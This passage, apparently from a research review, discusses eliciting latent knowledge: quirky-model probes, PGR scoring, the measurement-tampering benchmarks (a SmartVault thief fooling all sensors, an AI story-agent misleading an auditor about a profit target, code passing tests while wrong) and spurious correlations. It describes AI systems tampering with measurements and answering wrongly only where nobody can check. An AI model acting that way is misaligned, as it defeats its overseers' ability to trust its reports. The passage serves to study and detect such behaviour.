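| Score of 0 | The weak supervisor's accuracy | A probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts |
| Score of 1 | The strong model trained on correct labels | A probe trained to give correct answers on Alice's prompts |

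The most important difference is that the probe was trained only on correct labels. The 75% result shows that correct labels on easy questions can be enough to extract correct answers to hard ones, even from a model whose own output is wrong. That is close to what Christiano and colleagues hoped for when they proposed training a reporter on situations that people can judge. The result doesn't show that a student can overcome its supervisor's mistakes, because the probe never learned from a wrong answer.

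In the stricter test, the bottom of the scale was an average AUROC of 0.53, the top was 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79. A probe that produced random numbers would have an AUROC of 0.5 and so a PGR of about −0.09, close to the 0 of a probe that gives Bob's answers. A low PGR here could therefore mean imitation or noise, and only the AUROC on the disagreements shows which.

The average also combines tasks with very different results. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on sentiment but only 49% on subtraction. On the questions about authors, the models barely learned Bob's answers, so the gap that PGR divides by was almost zero, and one method's PGR was −23.8. The team therefore averaged the AUROCs before calculating the overall PGR.

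Prompt wording also affects PGR. For one model, Mistral 7B, the team replaced the standard prompt with a mixture of at least ten differently worded ones, and PGR averaged over all the methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The best method fell only from 0.87 to 0.83, but one that finds a probe largely without labels fell from 0.67 to about 0.

The truth may be easier to extract from quirky models than from a model that learned human errors in ordinary training. Quirky models were fine-tuned on correct answers to hard questions as well as easy ones, which may have made the truth unusually prominent in their activations. Mallen and colleagues warn that the fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the models' natural workings. They also point out that a model could use a method that never tracks the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions that nobody can check. Such a model would have no equivalent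 of Alice's prompts to train a probe on.

The name Bob is another artificial advantage, because it signals when the model will be wrong, and people's mistakes don't come with such a label. In a related experiment, the team trained a detector on probe outputs from Alice's easy questions and used it to flag anything unusual. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, but they may have responded partly to the name Bob, since it appeared in every untruthful example.

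Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later varied the design in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, training a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Both ordinary questioning and methods that examine the model's internals could uncover the word. This tests whether a method can find hidden knowledge, but there is no supervisor whose opinion the method could report by mistake.

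*Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the probe with a second persona, trained inside the model to reveal the model's knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) returns to quirky models and also measures how often its method falsely detects hidden knowledge. It describes the quirky material as a single set of 1,200 factual questions, whereas the original study used 12 datasets, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

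### Passing every check with the diamond gone

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a version of the SmartVault in Python. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code, which may add, remove or replace objects. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

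In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code that reports the shine and the description. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out as if it were there. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the measurements look right and the diamond is in the vault.

The training data consist of 5,000 simple "trusted" programs, where the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 "untrusted" programs, which have measurements but no correct labels. Ten percent of the untrusted programs are fake positives. The model first learns to predict the measurements, which stand in for the supervisor's labels. The task is then to make it report on the diamond itself.

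A reporter that only predicted whether all three measurements would look right would be correct on about 90% of the untrusted programs, but it would miss every successful theft. Roger and colleagues therefore compare only real and fake positives, and score a reporter by the probability that it rates a random real positive higher than a random fake one. A direct translator scores 1, while a perfect imitator of the measurements scores 0.5 because the measurements look right in both cases.

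The team made three other datasets:

- In a set of stories, an AI tries to reach a profit target or to convince an auditor that it has.
- In a set of altered texts, the reporter has to say whether a particular condition was met, when other conditions can cause similar alterations.
- In a set of short programs, a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. For instance, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first one instead, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

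One detection method uses failed attempts at tampering. If a thief fools two measurements but not the third, the measurements disagree, which shows that something is wrong even if no one knows where the diamond is. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such cases. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar inside the model, so that the probe would flag it too.

On the diamond data, this method and three others did better than the simple baselines. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how well they did. According to its results section, none came close to a probe trained on the correct labels, but according to its summary, four nearly matched it. On the stories, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on the trusted examples ranked fake positives above real ones, which is worse than a perfect imitator would do. The tampering probe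 also beat the baselines on the altered texts.

On the short programs, no method clearly beat the baselines. The models were poor at predicting whether a program would pass its tests, and even training on the correct labels gave weak results. The models may not have known which programs were wrong, so a low score on this dataset is little evidence of imitation.

The datasets are also artificial in other ways. GPT-4 labeled what was true in the stories, so the correct labels were a model's judgments. The altered texts and the short programs contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, so the tampering probe lacks the clue it was meant to use. Nobody searched for tampering that would get past the detectors. Roger and colleagues suggest doing this with AI agents trained to avoid detection, which would be a harder and much more realistic test.

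### When the background gives the wrong answer

Some supervisor errors arise without anyone writing them in. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it then mislabels a cow standing in a desert. Researchers call a misleading pattern like this a spurious correlation.

Photographs with unusual backgrounds can distinguish the two reporters. If the supervisor identifies animals by the background, an imitator calls a cow in the desert a camel, while a direct translator that recognizes the animal calls it a cow. When such photographs are rare, the difference barely affects overall accuracy. If they make up 5% of the test, a student that uses only the background is right 95% of the time but gets every unusual photograph wrong. Accuracy therefore needs to be reported separately for photographs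 with usual and unusual backgrounds.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study what happens when unusual examples are rare. They compare the share of these examples in the correctly labelled data that trained the supervisor with the share in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student. In their theoretical model, if the shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor given enough of the supervisor's labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

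Collecting a balanced set of photographs for the student could therefore backfire. A supervisor that has seen few photographs of cows in deserts may label them badly, and a balanced set would contain many more such photographs. Liu and colleagues' experiments on several image benchmarks supported the theory. One of these benchmarks, Waterbirds, shows birds against backgrounds that usually match where they live.

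As a remedy, they also propose training the student again on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the unusual examples, and it gave consistent improvements across ten pairs of supervisor and student. But it relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right, and a student that had thoroughly learned to use the background might be most confident where it was copying the supervisor.

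In the theory, both models can represent the right answer exactly, and the supervisor makes errors only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. But more examples might not help a person who can't tell whether a program is safe. Reporting accuracy by group also requires researchers to know what the groups are. They know to look for cows in deserts, but they may not know what kind of bug a reviewer overlooks.

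### Knowledge missing from the student's answers

A wrong answer on one of these tests doesn't show that the model has lost the right one. Burns and colleagues found evidence of this in ordinary weak-to-strong training, when they fitted probes to the final activations of the strong model. All the figures are averages over the same subset of language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe fitted on correct labels, model otherwise untouched | 72% |
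| Model fine-tuned on weak labels, then a probe fitted on correct labels | 78% |
| Model fine-tuned on correct labels | 82% |

Both probes had correct labels to learn from, so the labels alone can't explain why one was 6 points more accurate. Training on the supervisor's partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations. The better probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of a student given plain training on weak labels. Such a student can evidently represent more of the truth than it reports, so a PGR calculated from its answers would understate what it learned.

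Burns and colleagues connect this with earlier research on spurious correlations, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well. They suggest first training on weak labels to make the concept easier to read, then using a probe to read it. The second step is the difficult one because the 78% depended on correct labels, and a probe fitted on weak labels might also learn the supervisor's errors.

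The averages don't show where the extra 6 points came from. The probe may have done better on the supervisor's errors, or only on questions that the supervisor also got right. Researchers could find out by comparing the probe's *r* with the student's on examples that neither was trained on. If the probe corrected 70% of the supervisor's errors and the student only 30%, the student's activations would contain answers that it didn't report. If both corrected 30%, the activations might not contain the answers, or might contain them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

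### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors may be easier to copy than real ones. Each of Bob's rules fits in a sentence, and a student can learn that long questions have wrong labels without understanding people. Human misunderstandings can be much more irregular. A student might therefore imitate an artificial supervisor but not a human one, in which case a test with planted errors would overstate the risk of imitation.

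Common human mistakes could also be easier for a model to imitate than artificial ones, because pretraining on human writing may have made them familiar. A model has probably never seen anyone raise the first digit of every sum by one. Because of this concern, Burns and colleagues tested errors that are easy to copy.

The results with quirky models show that how human an error looks is a poor guide to how easily a model will copy it. Taking a region's largest city for its capital is a natural human mistake, but Mallen and colleagues found it hard to teach to their models. Raising the first digit of a sum is a much stranger mistake, yet the models learned it well enough to leave a wide gap between Alice and Bob.

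Researchers could measure how easily the strong model learns each kind of error by training some copies to predict the planted errors and others to predict people's recorded mistakes on a task with known answers. If the human mistakes took 100 examples to learn and the planted ones took 1,000, the planted test was too easy on the student, and researchers could conclude little about human supervision from a good result. If the numbers were reversed, a good result would be more reassuring, though an unrecorded human mistake could still be easier to copy than any in the test.

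Mallen and colleagues would like to see experiments with more natural supervision, such as people's preferences between responses, and with nothing in the prompt that reveals which labels are unreliable. The errors would then be real, but researchers could still score the reporters only on mistakes that someone can identify.
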